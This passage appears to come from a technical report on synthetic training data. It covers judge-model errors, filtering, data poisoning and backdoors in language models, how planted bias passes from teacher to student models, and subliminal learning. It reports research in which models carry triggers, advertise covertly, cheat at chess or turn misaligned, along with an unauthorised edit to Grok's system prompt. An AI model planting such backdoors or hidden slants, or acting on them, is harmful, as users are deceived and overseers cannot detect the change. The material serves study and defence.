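A judge model can look for errors without a source, using what it learned in training. Besides having the biases towards length and layout described earlier, it makes more mistakes when the question is hard or a strong model wrote the answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to problems with known solutions. Judges recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems, and they caught fewer errors when a stronger model had made them. Gupta and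 Joshi report the size of both effects. As the writing model improved, the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17%. Judges rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest.

Judges also tend to accept wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a matching rule accepted none. This matters most when the judge's verdict is the reward in reinforcement learning, because the student can learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a student's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:", which the judge had been accepting as correct.

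A judge from another company may still have learned the same falsehoods as the teacher, in which case it will mark them as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Pairs of more accurate models did so more often, even when they came from different companies.

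Tan and colleagues report a more hopeful result. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. However, two models are likely to match by chance when a question has only three wrong options, while the open questions Tan and colleagues used allow many different errors. They also counted only errors that both models repeated every time. Checking with a second model does help, but how much depends on the pair of models and the subject.

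Adding more judges soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ = 0.391, nine judges amount to 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors stayed correlated even between two different kinds of judge, and when the researchers moved to vendors' more expensive models.

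### Human experts and the size of a sample

Researchers usually test other checks against expert verdicts, so they seldom measure the experts' own error rate. In Gureja and colleagues' review, tests from junior and senior coders agreed with a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.07 for the model's tests. But the senior coders were revising the juniors' work, which would raise their agreement. Kohli found that human annotators' errors overlapped less than the judges' did, and that the annotators provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets.

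Huang and colleagues recommend that real medical systems send experts the claims that are both uncertain and high-stakes. This finds errors efficiently, but it doesn't show how many errors remain among the other claims. An expert would need to check a random sample of those claims to estimate that number.

If a share *p* of the records is wrong, a random sample of *n* records contains no errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 299, this is just under 5%, so an expert who reads 299 records and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. A dataset of 52,000 answers could still contain up to 520 wrong ones at that rate. Having the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 records.

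These figures assume that the expert recognises every error. If the expert misses half of the plausible errors, the sample for a 1% error rate must grow to 598 records. A random sample also contains few records on any rare subject. If 2% of the questions concern blood thinners, a sample of 299 records will include about six such questions, so a developer worried about drug interactions should sample that subject separately.

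### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Suppose 150 of 1,000 records are wrong, and a filter removes 80% of the wrong records and 10% of the right ones. It leaves 30 wrong records and 765 right ones, so 30/795, or about 3.8%, of the remaining data is wrong. In general, the error rate after filtering is

*e*(1 − *s*) / [*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)],

where *e* is the error rate beforehand, *s* the share of wrong records that the filter removes and *f* the share of right ones it removes. If the filter caught only 25.6% of the errors, as the medical system did when only refuted claims counted, 12.7% of the remaining data would be wrong.

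The 80% figure would normally come from a test on known errors, and the filter may catch a smaller share of the teacher's errors. Suppose the filter is a judge model that has also learned 90 of the teacher's 150 falsehoods as facts. It removes only 10% of those 90 but still removes 80% of the other 60. That leaves 81 shared errors and 12 others among 858 records, an error rate of 10.8% instead of 3.8%.

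Filtering also raised the proportion of errors that were shared falsehoods from 60% to 87%, so the remaining errors are more consistent with one another and easier for a student to learn. Running the same filter again would find little, since these records have already passed it. A developer needs a different source of evidence to measure the remaining errors.

### What filtering removes along with the errors

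In the simple example, the filter discards 85 correct records along with 120 wrong ones. Those 85 are unlikely to be a random sample. If a judge rejects 49% of correct answers to hard problems and 0.6% of correct answers to easy ones, a set of correct answers split evenly between hard and easy problems will be only 34% hard after filtering.

Gureja and colleagues saw a similar shift in code. They varied the number of tests each solution had to pass and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 solutions for each setting. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the model's scores by 3 points, but requiring more lowered them again. The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. In a separate comparison with looser checking, the model scored 6 points higher when its training data was weighted towards hard problems than when it was weighted towards easy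 ones.

Correctness still mattered, because when the problems were the same, training on solutions that passed the team's tests gave scores 3 points higher than training on solutions that failed. But requiring solutions to pass every test rejected good answers to hard problems, and accepting those that passed 60% to 80% of the tests often worked better. The looser rule did harm when the tests were weak. It also transfers badly to medical advice, where an answer with four true claims out of five may still include advice to take ibuprofen with warfarin.

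Other results are mixed. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained models on records of AI agents working at a computer terminal. Removing failed attempts made almost no difference on one set of tasks. On a harder set, it raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4 while halving the data, though the reported uncertainty on each score was more than 2 points. *SPARQ* (2025) found that harder generated problems were more often invalid but still useful for training. These studies measured skill at coding and reasoning, where a student model may learn a method from a flawed example, but a false statement about a drug contains no method to learn.

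*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that stricter checking does not always reduce a trained model's prediction error. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that, in a similar model, a selective filter reduces random error but pulls the data towards any bias in the checker's knowledge.

### Correcting preference pairs

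Factual checks can also repair preference labels. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a student on preference pairs without a separate preference model. They had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. Whenever the preferred answer was hallucinated and the other was factual, they swapped the two. They also had a model add plausible false claims to correct answers to create more pairs that clearly differed in factual accuracy.

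Their loss for each pair is

−log σ(β(*m* − λΔ*h*)),

where σ is the logistic function and β a scaling constant. The margin *m* measures how far the student has moved towards the preferred answer, relative to the other, since training began. Δ*h* is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 if the two have the same label. The team set λ to 100, so training continues to push hard on a pair with Δ*h* = 1 long after ordinary DPO would have eased off. In the warfarin record, the swap would put the advice to ask a pharmacist first, and the larger margin would give that pair extra weight.

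Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 42.4% of its answers before the extra training, 30.2% after ordinary DPO and 8.4% after the new method. Ordinary DPO made hallucination worse in five of the seven models tested, which supports the concern that preference labels reward confident falsehoods. The new method led to less hallucination than ordinary DPO in all seven, although Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated slightly more than before.

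GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so a student model that learned its mistakes would have them marked as correct. TruthfulQA, a benchmark with reference answers, gives a more independent measure. On its single-answer questions, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5%, a real gain but much smaller than the one measured by GPT-4o-mini's scoring.

### When a model's own beliefs are the better filter

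All these checks aim to keep true statements, but the most accurate data doesn't always produce the most accurate student. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, whose results on medical definitions appeared earlier, found the same pattern for biographies. After Mistral 7B was trained on Wikipedia text, Wikipedia supported 54.9% of the claims in its biographies. Training the model on its own text, filtered to keep claims that Wikipedia supported, raised this to 69.5%. Filtering by whether the model's internal state marked claims as true raised it to 76.6%, even though this filter left more false claims in the training data than the Wikipedia check did.

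The researchers call these internal judgements beliefs and read them with the probes described earlier. They trained each probe on claims about a separate group of people, titles or medical terms, using labels from an automatic comparison with Wikipedia. The method therefore needs some outside evidence, though far less than checking every claim would. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduce that need in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* by having a model write both true and false answers to train a similar detector.

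The probe's advantage probably comes from favoring claims that are familiar to the student model, since the claims it alone accepted were shorter and less detailed, and the gains were generally larger for rarer subjects. The probe selects claims that a particular student can learn safely, so a different student would need a new probe. The trained models also refused more often, with Mistral declining 29% of biography requests after this training, up from about 1%. In a medical assistant, some of these refusals would be right, but others would withhold correct advice the model could have given.

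Probing a second model can also help detect errors. Tan and colleagues tested probes on errors that models repeat every time, using a different dataset from the one the probes were trained on. A probe of the model that wrote the answer scored a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 69% to 79% of the time. Adding a probe of another model given the same answer raised this to between 79% and 88%.

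## Who could skew a dataset on purpose, and how much data it takes

The checks in the previous section are designed to find false statements, so they would miss a slant like that in the earlier painkiller example, where every answer is medically correct. A filter alone could produce such a slant. Suppose three brands suit a question equally well, and a teacher model recommends each in a third of its answers. If the filter discards half of the answers recommending the second and third brands, the first brand's share of the remaining data rises from a third to a half.

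### Entry points and the people who have access

The table lists six places where someone could make such a change, including the filter and the seed prompts, which are the questions and examples a developer starts from when generating data.

| Entry point | A change that would favour one painkiller | People with access |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher model | Training the teacher to prefer the brand | The model's owner, an insider, anyone who supplies its training data |
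| System prompt | Telling the teacher to describe the brand warmly | An insider, a data vendor |
| Seed prompts | Asking mostly about cases that suit the brand | An insider, a vendor, an outside contributor |
| Filter | Discarding answers that recommend rivals | An insider, a vendor |
| Preference labels | Marking answers that name the brand as better | A vendor's contractor, an insider, the judge model's owner |
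| Published dataset | Adding or replacing records | An outside contributor, whoever controls the hosting account |

An outside contributor can often influence a dataset without breaking into anything. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) noted in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that developers built instruction datasets partly from examples submitted by the public. Many developers also download public sets of human preference labels, as Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Best-of-Venom*. Contributors may even influence prompts that the developer generates. In the experiments by Alimaskina and colleagues described earlier, adding one line caused more of the generated questions to be about a plain paragraph.

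Data vendors have more control, and their customers may not know who wrote each example. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker could pay some of a vendor's contractors to write slanted examples. Thousands of people may work remotely on one dataset with little supervision, and a contractor could defend a slightly slanted answer as a matter of style.

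An insider at the developer can change the system prompt or the filter directly, and the finished dataset may not show either change. The model's owner controls all six entry points, and a government can influence them by placing legal duties on the owner.

### Open choices and concealed changes

The same editorial change to a dataset can be open or concealed. Anthropic publishes the constitution it uses to train Claude, so anyone can read it and object to the values in it. A pharmacy chain could announce that its assistant recommends the chain's own painkiller whenever several would work. If a vendor added that preference to the data without telling the chain, the trained assistant might behave the same way.

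Disclosure matters because people can respond only to a choice they know about. Customers can discount a disclosed preference or use another assistant, and researchers know what to test. If the preference is hidden, nobody has a particular reason to count how often the assistant names each brand. A change can also be hidden from only some people. An owner who tells staff to favour a brand may hide this from users, while an insider acting alone hides it from the owner as well. A disclosed choice can still be unfair or inaccurate, and publishing a principle doesn't reveal every example that a model wrote under it.

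Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, announced a plan of this kind. On 20 June 2025, he posted that xAI would use the next version of its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain Grok on the corrected version (Ngo, 2025). He also invited users to submit "divisive facts" for training, meaning politically incorrect statements that he considered true (Business Today, 2025). Musk stated his aim openly, but a dataset built this way would still depend on thousands of small decisions about what counts as an error, and few readers would see them.

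xAI did go on to build an encyclopedia, Grokipedia. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) describes it as a copy of Wikipedia to which Grok adds details and articles. Updates stopped in April 2026 and later resumed, according to a Russian news report by Монахова, in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, also gives it credit for finding obscure details. The existence of Grokipedia doesn't establish that xAI retrained Grok on it, however, and its mistakes don't measure any change in Grok's own answers.

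In another episode at xAI, in February 2025, an employee changed Grok's system prompt so that it would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation, The Decoder reports. xAI confirmed the change and said it was unauthorised. The change affected Grok's conversations with users, and the report doesn't connect it to training data. But a teacher model given the same instruction could have slanted every example it wrote about the two men. News reports are a poor guide to how often people covertly skew training sets, because anyone who did so would have good reason to keep quiet.

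Governments can steer models openly too. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A developer could meet that requirement at any of the six entry points. Developers in other countries who then used the resulting model as a teacher might unintentionally pass some of its behavior on to their own models.

### Poisoned instructions and preference labels

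Most measurements of how much data it takes to change a model's behaviour on purpose come from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to make the model behave in a chosen way. Much of this research is on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger.

Wan and colleagues planted training examples that taught models to treat any text mentioning a chosen name as positive, using "James Bond" as a stand-in for a politician or a product. As few as 100 poisoned examples in a training set of about 5,000 could be enough. The most successful attacks made models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misjudge nearly all negative texts that mentioned James Bond, across thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. The attacks did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text.

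Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. A version of the attack also worked when every planted example had a correct label, so a reviewer checking the labels would have found no errors. Removing the examples that were hardest for a model to fit eliminated much of the poison but also some clean data.

Someone could skew preference labels in a similar way. Baumgärtner and colleagues took two public preference datasets and added pairs in which the preferred answer mentioned Coca-Cola, Pfizer or one of four other targets favourably or unfavourably. The added pairs amounted to 1% of the larger dataset and about 5% of the smaller one. They then trained preference models and used them to compare planted answers with the answers that people had originally preferred.

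| Preference dataset | Clean model chose the planted answer | Poisoned model chose the planted answer | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (about 5% poisoned) | 22% | 88% | 72% and 72% |
| Larger (1% poisoned) | 65% | 90% | 73% and 73% |

A developer who tested these preference models only on ordinary pairs would have noticed nothing wrong. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect. In most experiments, one round doubled how often the language model mentioned the target in the tone the attacker wanted. Using separate data for the preference model and the language model weakened the attack.

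Estimates of how much data an attacker needs vary. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments from 2024 in which poisoning 0.5% of preference data planted a backdoor, and others in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new pairs may need a large number of them. These results may be compatible, since the amount depends on which behaviour the attacker wants and whether they can choose which records to alter. *RLHFPoison* (2023), an early attack, assumed the attacker had access to the whole preference dataset, which few contractors would have, and its largest model had 13 billion parameters.

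Some newer training methods score answers with a fixed rule, as in mathematics. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that these methods use no outside preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. Much alignment training can't use such a rule, because no script can check whether an answer about painkillers is fair to every brand.

### A nearly constant number of documents

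If poisoning a model required controlling a fixed percentage of its training data, even 0.1% of a modern pretraining set would be more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers do need a fixed percentage. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

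The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for a standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If success had depended on the percentage of poisoned text, the largest models should have been far harder to poison.

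The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is closer to alignment training. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so even a large amount of it gives the model no examples that contradict the planted rule. Packing many poisoned examples into each training step made the attack less efficient, so Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of steps on poisoned text to learn the behaviour.

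If this explanation is right, the figure of 250 may not apply to other kinds of skew. A general preference for one painkiller has no trigger, and ordinary training text contains many sentences about rival painkillers that would pull the model the other way. The share of slanted data may matter much more in that case. The health-advice experiments described earlier can't settle this, because every set had 6,000 answers, so the number of bad answers and their share always rose together.

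Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they planted simple behaviours and did not test whether these would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that planted behaviour can survive the training that turns a model into an assistant, in models with up to 4 billion parameters and mainly when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

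The experiments also did not test whether an attacker could get the documents into a real developer's training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, which suggests that placing a few hundred documents is feasible. However, developers filter web text before training, and gibberish is easier to filter out than fluent prose.

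### Does poison pass from teacher to student?

Synthetic data adds a step to an attack, because a poisoned teacher model has to include the planted content in its answers before a student model can learn it. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied a chain in which one developer unknowingly trains a poisoned model and a second developer uses it to generate data. The second developer chooses the queries, and the attacker can't change them.

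Ordinary poisoning mostly failed to spread. The team poisoned 2% of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and many of the backdoors worked more than 85% of the time when the trigger was present. Yet when these models answered ordinary queries, planted content appeared in somewhere between none and about 1% of the answers. (The paper's text puts the figure below 0.1%, but some values in its tables are higher.)

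The reason is that few queries touched the poisoned subject. Liang and colleagues examined more than 4.3 million queries from public training sets. Depending on the dataset and the planted subject, between 0.00% and 0.24% were relevant. The share of planted content in the generated data is

*r* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*,

where *q* is the share of queries that touch the poisoned subject, *a* is how often the teacher gives the planted response to those queries, and *b* is how often planted content leaks into answers about anything else. For ordinary poisoning, *b* is close to zero, so *r* can't be much larger than *q*. With *q* at 0.24%, even a teacher that gave the planted response every time would contribute only about 125 records to a dataset of 52,000. Poisoning the teacher more heavily raises *a*, which can't go above 100%, and leaves *q* unchanged.

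This protection depends on *b* staying low. Liang and colleagues redesigned the poison so that the teacher would insert planted content into answers on unrelated subjects. Planted content then often appeared in more than 50% of the generated answers, although poisoned examples still made up only 2% of the teacher's training data. Students trained on these answers showed the planted behaviour about as often as their teachers. When the team repeated the process over five generations of models, ordinary poisoning faded after the first, while the redesigned version persisted.

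The redesign often made the planted behaviour less reliable in the teacher itself, and it could be easy to notice. One generated explanation of faint galaxies was interrupted by a remark that OpenAI is the best technology company. If half of all answers contained a remark like that, the chance of finding none in ten random answers would be about one in a thousand. The queries also came from the same public datasets as the teacher's training examples. This probably helped the attack, because a developer's private queries would be harder to predict.

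An attacker who can predict the queries doesn't need the bias to spread to unrelated answers. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by adding 25 slanted examples to the 10,000 used to train a 9-billion-parameter teacher model. In these examples, summaries of product reviews included advertising for an invented shopping company. The teacher then advertised the company in 69.4% of its review summaries, and a smaller student model trained on the teacher's answers did so in 76.9%. Neither model advertised the company on other tasks, and scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

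Review summaries were one of ten equally common tasks in the student's training data, so *q* was about 10%, at least 40 times the shares that Liang and colleagues found. With *a* at 69.4%, about 350 of the student's 5,000 training examples, or 7%, would have contained the advertising, even though only a handful of the teacher's examples, or 0.25%, did.

A second version spread the advertising across many tasks, using 50 planted examples. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised the company in 5.6% of its answers and the student in 33.4%. The student probably advertised more because more than two-thirds of the teacher's answers on the student's training tasks contained the advertising. Anyone who reads a few records from such a dataset should easily notice the problem. The version limited to review summaries would be harder to notice, especially in a dataset with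 hundreds of tasks instead of ten.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how a teacher's censorship might pass to a student. If a teacher evades questions about a banned political subject, the student will see few evasions when only one query in a thousand concerns that subject, but may see many if a developer asks the teacher for thousands of lessons on modern history. Neither Liang's team nor Chaudhari's tested political censorship, and the formula doesn't account for a more general habit of avoiding controversy that a student might also pick up.

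Some developers train students on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token, as well as on the teacher's text. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdoors pass to students this way. Six existing backdoors mostly did not, because their triggers rarely appeared in the distillation data. They worked 10% to 93% of the time in the teachers but less than 6% of the time in the students.

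The team then built a backdoor for an attacker who can predict which public datasets developers will use for distillation. It worked in students up to about 60% of the time, and it sometimes transferred to them even when the attacker had guessed the wrong dataset. The planted behaviour rarely appeared in the teacher's written answers, so a reviewer reading the training text would have found almost nothing wrong.

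## How a trait can pass through unrelated data

In most of those attacks, the planted content was visible in the text, as when a poisoned teacher wrote advertising into its review summaries. A student can also acquire a trait from text that has no visible connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gave this effect its name. It appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

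### Owls and number sequences

The main experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt telling it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, such as "192, 437, 362".
3. A program discards any answer that contains something other than numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt, and ask this student about its favourite animal.

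A student based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time. Both students were fine-tuned on thousands of number lists, so the difference comes from the teacher's preference and not from any effect that such fine-tuning might itself have on how a model talks about animals.

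The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers, and harmful traits passed to the student as well as harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write number sequences, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In another version, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the team kept only reasoning that looked aligned and reached the right answer. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

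Better filtering may not stop the trait from passing through, because the team could not find anything to filter. The language models they asked to classify the data by trait could not do so reliably, and the team saw no sign of the trait in the many examples they read themselves.

The set-up resembles ordinary practice. Kutasov and colleagues also stripped added instructions from generated conversations before training, and an unwanted instruction could leave traces in such data in the same way.

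### Why one training step moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that some movement towards the teacher is hard to avoid. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did and takes one sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights end up no further from the teacher's than before.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, put the core of the argument into symbols. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it acquired the trait. Let *J* be the matrix that turns a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One step of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to shrink that difference, changes the student's weights by

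δ = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

⟨δ, Δ⟩ = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0,

because a squared length can't be negative. If the outputs show any trace of the teacher's change, the overlap is positive, and a small enough step brings the student closer. If they show none, the student stays where it is. The training inputs enter only through *J*, so they can be number lists, computer code or random noise.

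The proof requires Δ to be small, because outputs respond to weight changes in this simple way only near θ₀. It covers a single training step, while real training takes hundreds or thousands. It also shows that the student moves towards the teacher but not how far, so a student could move slightly towards an owl-loving teacher and still never name an owl.

The theorem doesn't apply to unrelated models because their weights don't correspond to one another. A student with different starting weights would compute its step with its own matrix instead of *J*ᵀ. The step's overlap with Δ would then no longer be a squared length, so it could be positive, negative or zero.

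Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after the first training step in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small image classifier like one that Cloud and colleagues had studied. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, but its network also had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learned only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, it then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

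The direction of training and the direction that would improve digit recognition were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they overlapped slightly on 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed this small overlap from every step, accuracy fell to about 10%, even though the student matched the spare outputs as closely as before. So the mechanism in the theorem can persist through a whole training run, at least in a tiny network. This correction would be hard to use as a defence because it requires knowing the trait in advance.

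How much of a trait passes to the student also depends on which outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had students copy only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. With a small fully connected network, the student confused the two about 41% as often as its teacher. With two convolutional networks, a common design for images, the students picked up almost none of the confusion. All of these students started with the same weights as their teachers, so meeting the theorem's main condition does not ensure a noticeable effect.

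### Different models

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, which the team attributes to OpenAI training both from the same checkpoint. This pattern is good evidence that the numbers don't contain a hidden meaning that any model could learn. If they did, the Qwen2.5 student should have learned it too.

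Later work found the limit to be less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models with public training histories so they could change one shared property at a time. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and measured how much that probability had risen in those students.

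| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

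Transfer therefore does not strictly require shared starting weights, but they make a large difference. The models in the first four rows have only 160 million parameters, and the test covered many training settings, some more favorable to transfer than others. For a developer, the riskiest case is probably a model that writes training data for its own successor. This is common in alignment work, and Self-Instruct and Constitutional AI are both examples.

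### What in the numbers carries the trait

The theorem does not specify which features of the text matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early proposal that some tokens are linked, or "entangled". A language model scores every possible next token from one internal vector, which has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so some tokens have to share directions. Raising the score of "owl" may then also raise the score of "087". A teacher that favors owls would write "087" slightly too often, and a student that learned this habit would become slightly more likely to say "owl".

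A calculation with invented figures shows how a reader could miss such a habit. Suppose a number normally makes up 1% of the numbers in a dataset, and the teacher's preference raises this to 1.2%. Someone who reads 100 sequences of ten numbers will see it about 12 times instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 10,000 sequences, it will appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000. Chance would usually produce a difference of only about 30, so training has a clear signal to learn from.

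Linked tokens can't be the whole explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect persisted when training used only tokens not linked to the animal. Schrodi and colleagues proposed that the effect instead depends on divergence tokens, the few points in a sequence where an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would write different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that leaving these tokens out of the training loss eliminated the effect.

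The two explanations differ on whether order matters. A linked number should have the same effect wherever it appears, but a divergence token depends on the numbers before it, so moving it should destroy the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers within answers destroyed the signal, as did paraphrasing text.

Tang and colleagues got a different result in smaller models. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. Then they took answers from the original model, which had no favourite animal, and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. This random data produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. Frequencies evidently carry part of the signal in some models. The share may shrink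 in larger or more heavily trained models, but no experiment has tested one family of models across that range.

Both accounts locate the signal in the data but don't explain how a student turns it into a fondness for owls. To explain this, Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that the system prompt causes in the teacher's internal activity, a single direction called a steering vector. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. In students that did acquire the trait, training had shifted internal activity in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

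Their account also predicts which traits will pass. For four of the 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the steering vector failed to make the original model favour the animal, and no student acquired the preference. The account fits the difficulty of transfer between models too, since adding the vector changes a model's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

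Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that a favourite animal is a very simple trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex ones in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer general instructions and removed everything that mentioned counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. The best steering vector they found raised the original model only to 48.8%, so a single direction does not seem to account for all of the student's improvement.

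In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on number sequences, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. The team also used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat at a chess game it could win only by cheating. Students trained on this teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Students of teachers without the vector tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

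These results come from favourable conditions. For the chess result and the 23.5% figure, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 likeliest tokens at each point, which hold much more information than the text alone. On the hardest task, predicting the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function, a student trained this way learned part of the function, while one trained on the text learned only the format of the answers. Dubiński and colleagues present their work as proof that complex traits can pass through unrelated data, but did not measure how often this would happen in practice. Someone who wanted a student to pick up a social bias could try to exploit the effect, or select existing data that has a similar effect through a property called log-linearity, as the next section explains.

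### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. A LoRA add-on can change each of a model's weight matrices in only a limited number of directions, and that number is its rank. Using Qwen2.5 7B and 10,000 number sequences, they found that transfer rose with rank and then fell. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight freely. If they were right, a developer could avoid the problem by not using LoRA.

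In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the rise and fall came from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily up to rank 256. Trained on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

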